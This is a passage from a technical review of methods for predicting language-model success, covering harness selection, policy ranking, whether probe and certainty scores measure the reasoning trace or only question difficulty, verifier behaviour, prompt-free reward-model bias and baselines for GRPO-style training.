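Their system, SHIFT, builds a harness step by step. A small language model reads the query and the current design, proposes changes, and predicts the design's utility, which combines success with cost. A tree search uses these predictions to compare many designs, and SHIFT runs only the chosen one. Unlike V0, SHIFT doesn't need a record of past results for each option, because the design itself describes the policy. It learns from harnesses that the researchers ran during training.

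Part of the training uses a ranking loss on pairs of harnesses that tried the same query:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\ m - (\hat{v}_{\text{better}} - \hat{v}_{\text{worse}})\}$$

Here v̂ is the predicted utility on the log-odds scale and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the better harness scores at least m higher than the other. Adding the same amount to every score for a query doesn't change the loss, so query difficulty cancels. V0's ranking loss compares two queries under one policy, so the policy prior cancels instead. SHIFT's loss fits the task of choosing a policy because it compares harnesses on the same query.

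V0's ablation study supports the same conclusion. A version trained with only a ranking loss, but apparently on pairs that included different policies, had an across-policy accuracy of 0.848, slightly above the full V0's. Its within-policy AUC was only 0.621, so the best loss for choosing policies was not the best for choosing queries.

Sagar and colleagues tested SHIFT on 9,193 tasks from six benchmarks, using Gemini 3.5 Flash in every harness. Average accuracy was 79.9%, 7.2 points above the best of 17 other methods. A lower-token mode reached 74.5% and used 32% fewer tokens than the best other method.

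Almost all of the 7.2 points came from two benchmarks. SHIFT led the strongest alternative by 30 points on office documents and by 15 on general assistant tasks, which alone would raise a six-benchmark average by 7.5 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recognizing the type of task, as in Lee's study. Comparing SHIFT with the best fixed harness for each benchmark would show how much it gains from reading the individual query.

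### Ranking policies overall

An overall ranking requires only the policy priors, but estimating them can take a long time. Robot trials are slow, so researchers often run just 20 or 30 per policy. If A and B were robot policies with success rates of 0.60 and 0.40, B would have more successes than A about 7% of the time after 20 trials each. The risk of at least one ranking error grows with the number of policies.

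*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) ranks robot policies while limiting the probability of any error in the ranking. A standard way to limit this probability, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among all pairs of policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so a total risk of 10% leaves about 0.5% for each pair. Tests this strict need many trials.

AnyRank also divides the risk among the pairs, but once there is enough data to decide one comparison, it reassigns that comparison's share to the undecided ones. Researchers can check the results as often as they like without invalidating the tests, so they can stop at any time or direct new trials to policies that are hard to separate. With four policies, AnyRank needed around half as many trials as Bonferroni.

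AnyRank uses predictions only at the start, to plan how to divide the allowed risk of error among pairs of policies. A simulator or an earlier set of trials can supply a rough estimate of each policy's performance, and AnyRank gives a larger share of the risk to pairs whose estimates are far apart. Such pairs should be quick to settle, which frees their share for harder ones. The researchers must fix this plan before the first trial, and only real trials count as evidence. A bad prediction can therefore waste trials, but it can't raise the probability of an error above the limit.

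In one test, the predictions came from a model that generates video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. For six of the seven policies, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.05 with real performance. AnyRank still kept its guarantee and needed about as many trials as a version without predictions. Even on a towel-folding task where the correlation was 0.89, Badithela and colleagues needed 195 trials with predictions and 204 without.

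Relying more heavily on predictions was riskier. A version that tested pairs one at a time, in order of predicted difficulty, finished the towel task in 188 trials. With more policies, it sometimes got stuck on a hard pair and settled fewer comparisons overall.

To keep its guarantee, AnyRank may leave policies tied. After 5,106 evaluations of seven policies, it had separated the two weakest from the rest and from each other, but had not ordered the other five. Several methods based on people's preferences between pairs of policies ranked all seven from the same trials, but their rankings disagreed with one another and changed as more data came in.

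## Do scores of reasoning traces measure the trace or the problem?

A score used to choose among one policy's attempts at the same query should depend on what each attempt contains, because only trace contribution matters to that choice. Researchers often test such scores in a way that can't show whether they depend on an attempt's content.

In the earlier example, policy A had 200 rollouts, 100 on algebra and 100 on geometry. Suppose a score meant to measure the quality of A's reasoning depends only on whether the text mentions an angle, so algebra traces score high and geometry traces score low. The score is useless for picking the best geometry attempt, because all 100 get the same value. Yet its AUC is 0.86, which makes it look like a decent measure of reasoning quality, because it ranks the traces the same way a difficulty-only model does.

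### Splitting the AUC by question

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) sorts the pairs of successes and failures behind an AUC into those from the same question and those from different questions. The average over all pairs is then a weighted average of the two groups:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. (The within-policy AUC used for V0 holds the policy fixed instead of the question.)

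Of the 9,600 pairs in A's rollouts, 475 are pairs of algebra attempts and 1,875 are pairs of geometry attempts, so λ is 0.245. The angle score ties on all 2,350, and ties count half, so its within-question AUC is exactly 0.5. The same is true of any score that depends only on the question. The angle score ranks 7,125 of the other 7,250 pairs correctly, or 98.3%, which brings the weighted average to 0.86.

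With only two questions, same-question pairs still have some influence. If every question has the same number of attempts, λ is at most one divided by the number of questions, or 1% on a test with 100 questions. A score that ranked attempts at the same question perfectly but was at chance on all other pairs would then have a pooled AUC of about 0.505.

Many studies sample only one attempt per question. They have no same-question pairs, so λ is zero and the within-question part can't be measured. Researchers can still check whether the score predicts better than a baseline built from the question alone, but they need more than the pooled AUC to do so.

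A high between-question AUC doesn't prove that a score measures difficulty either, because a score that detected every error from the trace itself would have an AUC of 1 in both groups.

In these studies, "difficulty" usually means how often one particular policy solves the question. This success rate depends on policy-query fit as well as query difficulty.

### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how high an AUC is possible without reading any trace, using 192,315 public answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each answer's score was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. These scores gave an AUC of 0.873. Published AUCs for predictors that use a model's internal activity during reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95.

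The result isn't specific to mathematics. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917.

This score is wrong on every same-question pair. If two of four attempts succeed, each successful attempt has one success among the other three and scores 1/3, while each failed attempt has two and scores 2/3. The score still reached 0.873 because so few pairs come from the same question.

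A high score for a difficulty measure shows what difficulty could explain, but not what the published predictors use. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), David reported that one such predictor reached an AUC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. It was a probe, a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity. To find out what such a probe uses, Bulut trained a similar one on 128 mathematics problems, using a public collection with 256 attempts at each problem by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

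The pooled AUC at the fourth token was 0.849, so the reconstruction worked. Bulut then tested the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The AUC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to token 512.

The pooled AUC also dropped quickly, to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 on. A measure of how the attempt is going should improve as the attempt proceeds. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the prompt that is still present in the activity at the first few tokens and fades as the model writes.

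A probe trained mostly to separate problems might miss a weak signal about attempts, so Bulut ran two more checks after seeing the main results. The first subtracted each problem's average activity before training, which removes most of what identifies the problem. The resulting probe was at chance at token 4 and reached an AUC of 0.556 at token 32. The second check trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three of them reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. This is probably not luck, because the best of the 22 reached only 0.53 to 0.76 when Bulut shuffled the labels.

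These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were a quarter to a sixth as long as the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning. In the third, the failed and successful attempts were similar in length but differed in content from the start.

A separate test, with its rules fixed in advance, compared a baseline that uses only the problem's text, topic and rated difficulty with the same baseline plus early signals. For two small models, the AUC was 0.83 without the early signals and 0.85 with them. The test set had only 17 problems, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to +0.17, so the result doesn't rule out a useful gain.

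The within-question result is much stronger evidence, but it covers one 7-billion-parameter model, one set of mathematics problems and the first 512 tokens. Bulut doesn't claim that larger models or later parts of a trace contain no information about the attempt.

### Comparing a partial trace with a fresh start

Even a direct estimate of a partial trace's value can mislead. Researchers usually estimate this value by sampling continuations with a token limit. As the trace gets longer, less work remains, so at some point the rest of the solution fits within the limit. The estimated value then jumps, which can make it look as if the policy has just produced a crucial step.

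Bulut checked for this by also restarting from the problem alone, with as many tokens as the partial trace and its continuation used together. The test covered 178 combinations of 89 problems and two small models. Only one combination met all three conditions: continuing the trace had a high success rate, that rate was well above the rate for the restart with equal tokens, and a restart with 4,096 tokens could not match it.

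The traces still had some value. Bulut examined 13 long traces whose continuations usually succeeded. In all nine cases where the token totals could be matched exactly, continuing the trace succeeded more often than restarting, by a median of 31 percentage points. But in 11 of the 13 cases, restarting with the largest budget tested also reached Bulut's 75% success threshold. The traces mostly saved tokens on problems the model could solve anyway. How much a trace contributes therefore depends on the budget, which the usual definition of value leaves out.

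### Certainty about the question and about the answer

Another common score is the policy's certainty. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and certainty is high when the probability is concentrated on one of them. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of certainty on five reasoning models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

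One measure, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the answer. It ranked 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly and 80.1% of different-question pairs. The pooled AUC was 0.799, close to the different-question result, because different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total. The share of pairs ranked correctly was higher for different-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, test and measure.

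The within-question signal varied a lot between models. With each question counted equally, the logit gap had an AUC of 0.674 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B. A certainty score that helps choose among one model's answers may therefore be nearly useless for choosing among another's.

Some of the advantage on pairs from different questions comes from questions that a model always or never solves. These can't contribute same-question pairs, but they are often easy to rank against other questions. The question with the higher success rate also had the higher average certainty in 74.0% of comparisons over all questions, but in only 66.6% when Zhou and colleagues kept just the questions with both right and wrong answers. The difference between that 66.6% and the within-question AUC of 0.615 was no longer statistically clear.

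Information that distinguishes questions also appears earlier in a trace than information that distinguishes attempts at the same question. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions about as well as longer stretches did, but short openings gave almost no indication of which attempt at a question would succeed. That signal was stronger near the end, where certainty over just the tokens of the final answer had a within-question AUC of 0.633.

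Zhou and colleagues used this difference to save compute. Their method samples attempts until 32 have high-certainty openings or the total reaches 256, so hard questions usually get more attempts. It then takes a vote that gives more weight to answers with high certainty in their last 500 tokens. Accuracy was 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for an ordinary majority vote over 256 attempts, and the method used 82% fewer tokens. Using the early scores saved tokens but slightly lowered accuracy, while using the late scores raised accuracy for four of the five models.

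### Signals that remain when the question is fixed

The best counterexample to Bulut's early null result comes from Kirin (2026), *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Kirin trained probes on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The tasks were artificial logic questions with the answers True, False or Unknown. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded attempts that had already stated an answer by then.

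Difficulty explained much of the pooled result here too. In the first experiment, the probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the baseline, which used the model's certainty. On 1,164 new questions, Kirin added facts about each question to the baseline, such as how many steps its proof needed. The baseline then reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683.

But on pairs of attempts at the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time, while the baseline did so 52% of the time. The test had only 73 pairs, from 43 questions, and the interval around the 74% is 64% to 83%. In a larger check with 237 pairs, the probe ranked the correct attempt higher 71% of the time.

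The probe seems mostly to have detected answers given too early. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its final answer sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and only 52% of the others. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did as well as the probe, so the information was visible in the text. This pattern resembles the two problems in Bulut's data where failed attempts were unusually short. Answering too soon is a useful fact about the attempt, but detecting it doesn't require judging whether any step is sound.

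The signal may also be specific to the task. Kirin's probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 same-question pairs on grade-school mathematics problems and, on another version of the model, 57% of 102 logic pairs. Both intervals include chance.

Probes have more to detect later in a trace. As Bulut notes, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported AUCs above 0.9 in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) for probes placed where a trace states an intermediate answer. One trace can contain both right and wrong intermediate answers, and a score that depends only on the question can't tell them apart. Bulut predicts that the AUCs will fall considerably once someone controls for difficulty, but hasn't tested this.

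Some evidence about finished traces suggests that difficulty isn't the whole story. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled continuations from many points in wrong traces by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sorted the traces into three types:

- In a capability gap, the policy had almost no chance from the start.
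- In a near miss, it could still have succeeded from every point they checked.
- In the remaining traces, the chance of success collapsed partway through.

More than half of the wrong traces were classified as capability gaps. In these cases, the policy and the problem practically determined the outcome before the trace began.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

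For the larger model, the probe wrongly gave a probability of success of at least 0.5 to about four fifths of capability gaps and 81% of the traces that collapsed partway, but to only 47% of near misses. If it had mainly measured difficulty, it should have given capability gaps the lowest scores. So it must have used something other than the policy's chance on the problem, though not necessarily the quality of the reasoning. The pattern also depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe, trained differently on the same internal activity, tended to score collapsed traces lower than near misses, the opposite of the first.

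### When recognizing hard questions is enough

Suppose a company has its system's answers to many questions, one per question, and wants to find as many errors as possible but can check only 5% of the answers by hand. A score that reflects question difficulty is valid for this purpose, because answers to hard questions are more likely to be wrong.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, studied this decision with three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer. One score was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was right, and the other came from a probe on its internal activity during the judgment. When only 5% of answers could be reviewed, the probe found more errors than the "yes" probability in all six combinations of model and problem set. The gain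 ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4.

AUC can hide such a gain. If R(m) is the share of errors found when people review a fraction m of the answers, and π is the share of answers that are wrong, then

$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$$

AUC therefore averages over every possible review budget, so a budget of 80% of answers counts as much as one of 5%. For Qwen2.5 on grade-school problems, Gulati and Wunder could not establish a difference in AUC between the two scores, but at the 5% budget the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other score did.

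The source of the information matters again if the company reruns doubtful questions instead of checking them by hand, because a rerun can fix a near miss but will rarely fix a capability gap. Gulati and Wunder reran 10% of the questions several times and took a majority vote. Choosing those questions with the probe worked better than choosing them at random in both experiments, but it worked better than using the model's own judgment only for the model that was worse at judging.

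### What makes a verifier accept an answer?

Many systems use a second language model as a verifier, which works through a solution and labels it correct or incorrect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both policies and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. They measured each query's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.

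Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but there was no clear trend in how many wrong answers they rejected. This is probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. If the verifier's own solution is wrong, a correct answer will appear wrong. On hard problems, the verifier's reasoning contained a solving error in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

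The strength of the policy mainly affected how often its wrong answers were rejected. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every policy had got wrong at least once, so differences in which problems the policies failed can't easily explain the gap. Weaker policies often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, while stronger ones tended to carry an early error through an otherwise consistent argument.

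These differences affect how informative a verdict is. Suppose a policy solves 25% of a set of problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 48% of the accepted answers are correct. If it rejects only 17% of them, 27% of the accepted answers are correct, barely more than the 25% without a verifier.

A stronger verifier helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve them. Accuracy here is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy leveled off at about 0.65. On easy problems, gains were especially large among verifiers that could already solve around 90% of them.

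Checking can therefore partly make up for a weaker policy. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Rewards that barely depend on the prompt

A score can also have the opposite flaw and depend too little on the question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) investigates this in reward models trained on human preferences. Each training example has a prompt, a response that people preferred and one that they rejected, and training increases the reward gap between the two responses. Since a given pair usually appears with only one prompt, a reward model can learn to widen the gap from the responses alone, for example by favoring the longer one.

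Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, by replacing the prompts with others from the same data. The reward gaps stayed centered on their original values, even though the responses no longer matched their prompts.

They split the reward for a response y to a prompt x into two parts:

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{related}}(x, y) + r_{\text{free}}(y)$$

The prompt-free reward is the same whatever the prompt, and the prompt-related reward is the rest. To make the split unique, they require that the prompt-related preferences contain no information about the prompt-free ones and are otherwise as varied as possible. They prove that this amounts to a simple condition on the reward gap Δr between two responses:

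$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average is over possible prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have led to these two responses. The function σ turns a gap into a probability of preference. Once the prompt-free gap is subtracted, neither response should be the favorite on average. The left side falls steadily as the prompt-free gap increases, so a computer can find its value by repeatedly halving the search range, without training another model.

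For example, suppose three prompts are equally likely, and the gap is 3 with the actual prompt and 2 and 1 with the other two. The prompt-free gap is the average, 2, so only the remaining 1 depends on the actual prompt.

Mao and colleagues used the split to choose training examples. At each step, they trained the reward model on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and returned the others to the pool for later. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.82 for a model based on Llama-3-8B and from 0.66 to 0.75 for one based on Mistral-7B. In a smaller experiment, they made the longer response the preferred one in 80% of the training pairs, and the method raised accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%.

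These gains show that the training method works, but not that the split is accurate. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may not be a sum of two such parts, so they don't use the prompt-related reward directly as a score.

Their split is easy to confuse with the split between trace and difficulty, but the two remove different things:

| What the score depends on | Within-question AUC | If someone swaps the prompt |
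|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Exactly 0.5 | The score can change |
| Only the response | Can be high or low | The score stays the same |
| How well the response answers the question | Can be high or low | The score can change |

A within-question test detects a score that depends only on the question, but it can miss one that depends only on the response. If A's longer geometry attempts tend to be correct, a score that just counts words will do well on the test. Swapping the prompt reveals the problem, because the score stays the same when the question changes.

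The prompt-related reward also doesn't measure difficulty. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the reward gap. The remainder is closer to an interaction between prompt and response, much as policy-query fit is an interaction between policy and query.

The two problems can also occur together. A mathematics trace usually restates the question, so a score based only on the trace can still reflect how easy the question is. Comparing traces for the same question would reveal this, but swapping the prompt wouldn't.

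Prompt-free information can be useful. The haste that Kirin's probe detected, for example, is a warning sign on many questions. Such information becomes a bias when the score rewards a feature such as length even on prompts where a short answer is better.

A later method rewards responses for being recognizably about their prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and used the decoder's error as an extra signal in training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. On its own, the decoder scored an original response above a stylistically altered copy in up to 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. That makes sense, since a wrong solution to a geometry problem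 is just as clearly about geometry as a correct one.

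## How should training combine a prediction with fresh attempts?

Policy A solves the algebra query 95% of the time, so earning a reward of 1 for solving it during training is weak evidence that this answer was better than A's usual ones. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, which is an estimate of the reward the policy can expect on this query. The policy learns from the difference, called the advantage.

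### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

A policy gradient method changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises its expected reward J. For answers y to a query q, that direction is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid q)\,\big]$$

The term ∇ log π(y | q) is the change in the weights that makes answer y more likely, and the reward sets how strongly to apply it. Now replace r with r − b. If b doesn't depend on y, the part that b contributes averages out to zero:

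$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\,b\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid q)\,\big] = b\sum_y \pi(y \mid q)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid q)}{\pi(y \mid q)} = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid q) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. So the expected gradient stays the same even if b is a terrible estimate.

Subtracting a good estimate of the policy's success rate from the reward, as a baseline, makes training updates less noisy. Suppose policy A solves the geometry query 25% of the time and has a single weight, the log-odds of solving it. The gradient term is +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average update without a baseline is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75, or about 0.19. With a baseline of 0.25, the average is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.25) × (−0.25), which is the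 same, but the standard deviation across rollouts falls from 0.32 to 0.22.

The ideal baseline gives more weight than the expected reward does to answers that would change the policy more. In this toy case it is 0.75, which removes the noise entirely. Calculating it for a real language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually use the expected reward instead, as Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shrinking the Variance*.

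### What belongs in the baseline

With that simplification, a baseline is good if the squared advantage is small on average. For a query with success rate s, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2] = s(1-s) + (b-s)^2$$

The first part is luck, which no baseline can remove, and the second is the baseline's own error. Averaged over queries, the result is the Brier score of the baseline as a forecast. Here is how different baselines do for policy A, with equal numbers of algebra and geometry attempts:

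| Baseline | Algebra | Geometry | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Policy prior | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Query difficulty | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Prior and difficulty, added | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Exact success rates | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The policy prior, which the V0 paper calls a "shortcut", achieves three quarters of the possible reduction by itself, and difficulty and fit supply the rest. All three are legitimate here because none depends on the answer A writes. With the exact rates as a baseline, a correct geometry answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and a correct algebra answer only +0.05, so A learns from how much better the attempt was than A's usual performance on that query.

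A predictor that ranks queries correctly can still be a poor baseline. The inflated predictor from the first section ranks A's queries perfectly, but it is a worse baseline than A's plain average.

### A learned critic or a group average

PPO's critic can use what it has learned from other queries, but training with a critic takes roughly twice as much memory and optimization as training without one, according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026).

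GRPO's group average is always up to date because it comes from the current policy's own attempts at the query, but it is noisy. With four rollouts of the geometry query, its standard error is 0.22, almost as large as the success rate of 0.25.

A group average also breaks the rule in the proof, because it includes the reward of the answer under evaluation. For a plain average the damage is slight. With G rollouts,

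$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{\text{others}}\big)$$

so the expected update has the right direction and is merely a little smaller, by the same factor for every query. A variant called RLOO averages only the other rollouts and avoids the issue. GRPO normally also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Zeng and colleagues cite findings that this division biases training without improving results.

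A more accurate group average takes more rollouts per query, which leaves fewer queries in a batch of fixed size. Choi and colleagues work out what this costs. If a batch has B rollouts in total and m for each query, the noise in the gradient is

$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The first term comes from differences between rollouts for the same query, and the second from differences between queries. Going from one rollout per query to eight multiplies the second term by eight. To check this, Choi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with fixed baselines from earlier rollouts, so that only the allocation differed. They estimated higher gradient noise with eight rollouts per query at every step, and the gap was wider when the batch mixed several subjects.

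If a value model's prediction can replace most of the rollouts in a group, those rollouts can go to other queries. This is the main practical reason to use a value model in training.

### Do group averages misjudge hard queries?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a second objection to group averages. It considers only groups with mixed results, since the policy learns nothing when all rewards in a group are equal. If the policy solves a query 5% of the time and each group has eight rollouts, about two thirds of groups contain no success. The mixed groups have an average success rate of 0.15, three times the true rate, because each must contain at least one success. A correct answer then gets an advantage of about 0.83 instead of 0.95. On easy queries, the average in mixed groups is too low, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

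Yang and colleagues prove this for every success rate other than 0.5, and they state that the average is unbiased over all groups. In groups with no success, GRPO subtracts 0 where it should subtract 0.05, which is the opposite error to the one in mixed groups. Over mixed and uniform groups together, the formula above gives an expected update of exactly seven eighths of the true gradient, for hard and easy queries alike. Dropping the uniform groups doesn't change this, since their updates are zero. So without the division by the standard deviation, the bias in mixed groups doesn't make the policy learn too little from hard queries on average.

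Their remedy still improved results. It keeps a running estimate of the policy's success rate over recent batches, in effect a policy prior, and treats a query as hard if its group average is below that estimate. It then multiplies each advantage by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with the gap between the two. Suppose A's running estimate is 0.60 and two of eight geometry answers are correct. The group average is 0.25, so the gap is 0.35. Apart from a constant scale, correct answers then count 1.42 times as much and wrong ones 0.70 times as much.

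Across three language models and three training algorithms, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the score rose from 46.5 to 48.7. It was 47.8 to 48.1 when a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 replaced the running estimate, so most of the gain didn't require knowing the policy's record. That part may come simply from rewarding rare successes more strongly, whether or not there was a bias to correct.

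### Borrowing from other queries

Zeng and colleagues use the policy's average more directly. Their baseline mixes a query's own average with the average over the rest of the batch:

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,\bar r_{\text{query}} + \lambda\,\bar r_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{v}{v+s}$$

Here v is the noise in a query's average and s is the spread of true success rates across queries. The idea goes back to the statisticians James and Stein, who showed that pulling several estimated averages toward a common value reduces their total error.

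For policy A, in a large batch split evenly between queries like the algebra one and queries like the geometry one, λ is 0.49 with two rollouts per query, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight. The policy prior should therefore get about half the weight when there is almost no other evidence, and less as evidence accumulates. Suppose A solves a geometry query on its first attempt and fails the next three. For the first attempt, the average of the other three is 0, while the mixed baseline is about 0.15, which is closer to the true success rate of 0.25.

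Zeng and colleagues leave each answer's own reward out of both averages and out of λ, so the proof still applies. In four experiments, their method reduced the estimated gradient noise by 11% to 67% compared with RLOO. In a test on grade-school mathematics with a small model and five random seeds, it beat the best of five other baselines by 0.4 points with two rollouts per query, 0.9 with four and 0.6 with eight. The gains are modest, but the method needs no value model and almost no extra computation.

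### Mixing in V0's prediction

*V0.5* replaces the batch average with something more specific, V0's prediction for the query at hand. Rewards here are 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a predicted success rate of 0.75 becomes a predicted reward V of 0.5. After k rollouts with an average reward of v̄, the baseline is

$$b = w\,\bar v + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{D}{D + 1/k}, \qquad D = \max\!\big(0,\ (\bar v - V)^2 - \tfrac{1}{k}\big)$$

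D estimates the squared error of the prediction. The term 1/k is the largest variance that an average of k such rewards can have. If the squared gap between prediction and rollouts is no larger than that, the method attributes the gap to luck and uses the prediction alone. With V = 0.5 and four rollouts, the possible outcomes are:

| Correct answers | Average reward | Weight on rollouts | Baseline | More rollouts? |
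|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.89 | −0.83 | Yes |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | No |

With two correct answers, the squared gap is 0.25, which equals the allowance for noise, so the baseline stays at 0.5. With no correct answers, the squared gap is 2.25 and D is 2, so the rollouts get a weight of 2/2.25.

D also determines whether to sample more. Sampling continues until k reaches 1/√c − 1/D, where c is the assumed penalty for one rollout. Zhang and colleagues set c to 0.0039, which caps the group at about 16. If no answers are correct, the target is 15.5, so the policy writes two more and k is checked against the target again. To keep the hardware busy, sampling stops for the whole batch once fewer than a quarter of its queries need more answers.

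One benefit is that the model can still learn from groups whose answers all get the same reward. If all four answers are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, while this method gives each +0.5.

The test for a bad prediction is rather lenient. Suppose the value model accounts for A's strength and the query's difficulty but not for how well A suits the query, so it predicts 0.45 for geometry, where A's true success rate is 0.25. With four rollouts, the test misses this error 63% of the time. The missed error adds noise to the gradient but no bias, since the prediction doesn't depend on the answer.

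Giving the rollouts weight can introduce bias, because v̄ includes the answer's own reward. If the other three answers are wrong, the baseline is −0.25 when this one is right and −0.83 when it is wrong. This dependence shrinks updates by an amount that varies with the results, which changes how much each query counts in training, whereas the same kind of dependence in GRPO shrinks all updates equally. Zhang and colleagues prove that the baseline's average error is at most 1/√k, but their argument connecting that error to gradient noise assumes that the baseline is independent of the answer.

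They trained one policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on DAPO-Math-17k and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. They report faster learning than with GRPO or DAPO (a GRPO variant that discards uniform groups and samples replacements), and a final improvement of more than 10% on some benchmarks. Even without extra sampling, their method with four or eight rollouts per query outperformed GRPO with 16. With one or two rollouts, training failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues explain that in groups this small, a single wrong answer is often enough to outweigh a good prediction.

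The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of V0's prediction. The experiments kept the total number of rollouts per step constant, so the run with four rollouts per query had four times as many queries in each batch as the GRPO run. Choi and colleagues' analysis implies that this alone reduces noise. GRPO or RLOO with four rollouts per query would have been a fairer baseline. The experiments also didn't include a run with the policy's average in place of V0's prediction, which would show how much the information about individual queries contributes.

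The test also favored V0, because its training data included checkpoints of the same 4B model. How well the method works with an unfamiliar policy, or on tasks other than mathematics, is still unknown.

### Reading the baseline from the policy itself

Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, uses the policy's internal activity while the policy works, so it needs no separate description of the policy. A linear probe predicts the success rate on the query from the activity at the end of the query and at the end of the reasoning, plus measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. The probe keeps training alongside the policy, as a PPO critic does, but adds negligible overhead.

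The activity during a rollout contains clues about whether that rollout will succeed, so using it in that rollout's own baseline can cancel the learning signal. If a probe recognized every success, the baseline would be 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, all advantages would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. POISE therefore samples two rollouts per query and computes the baseline for each from the activity of the other.

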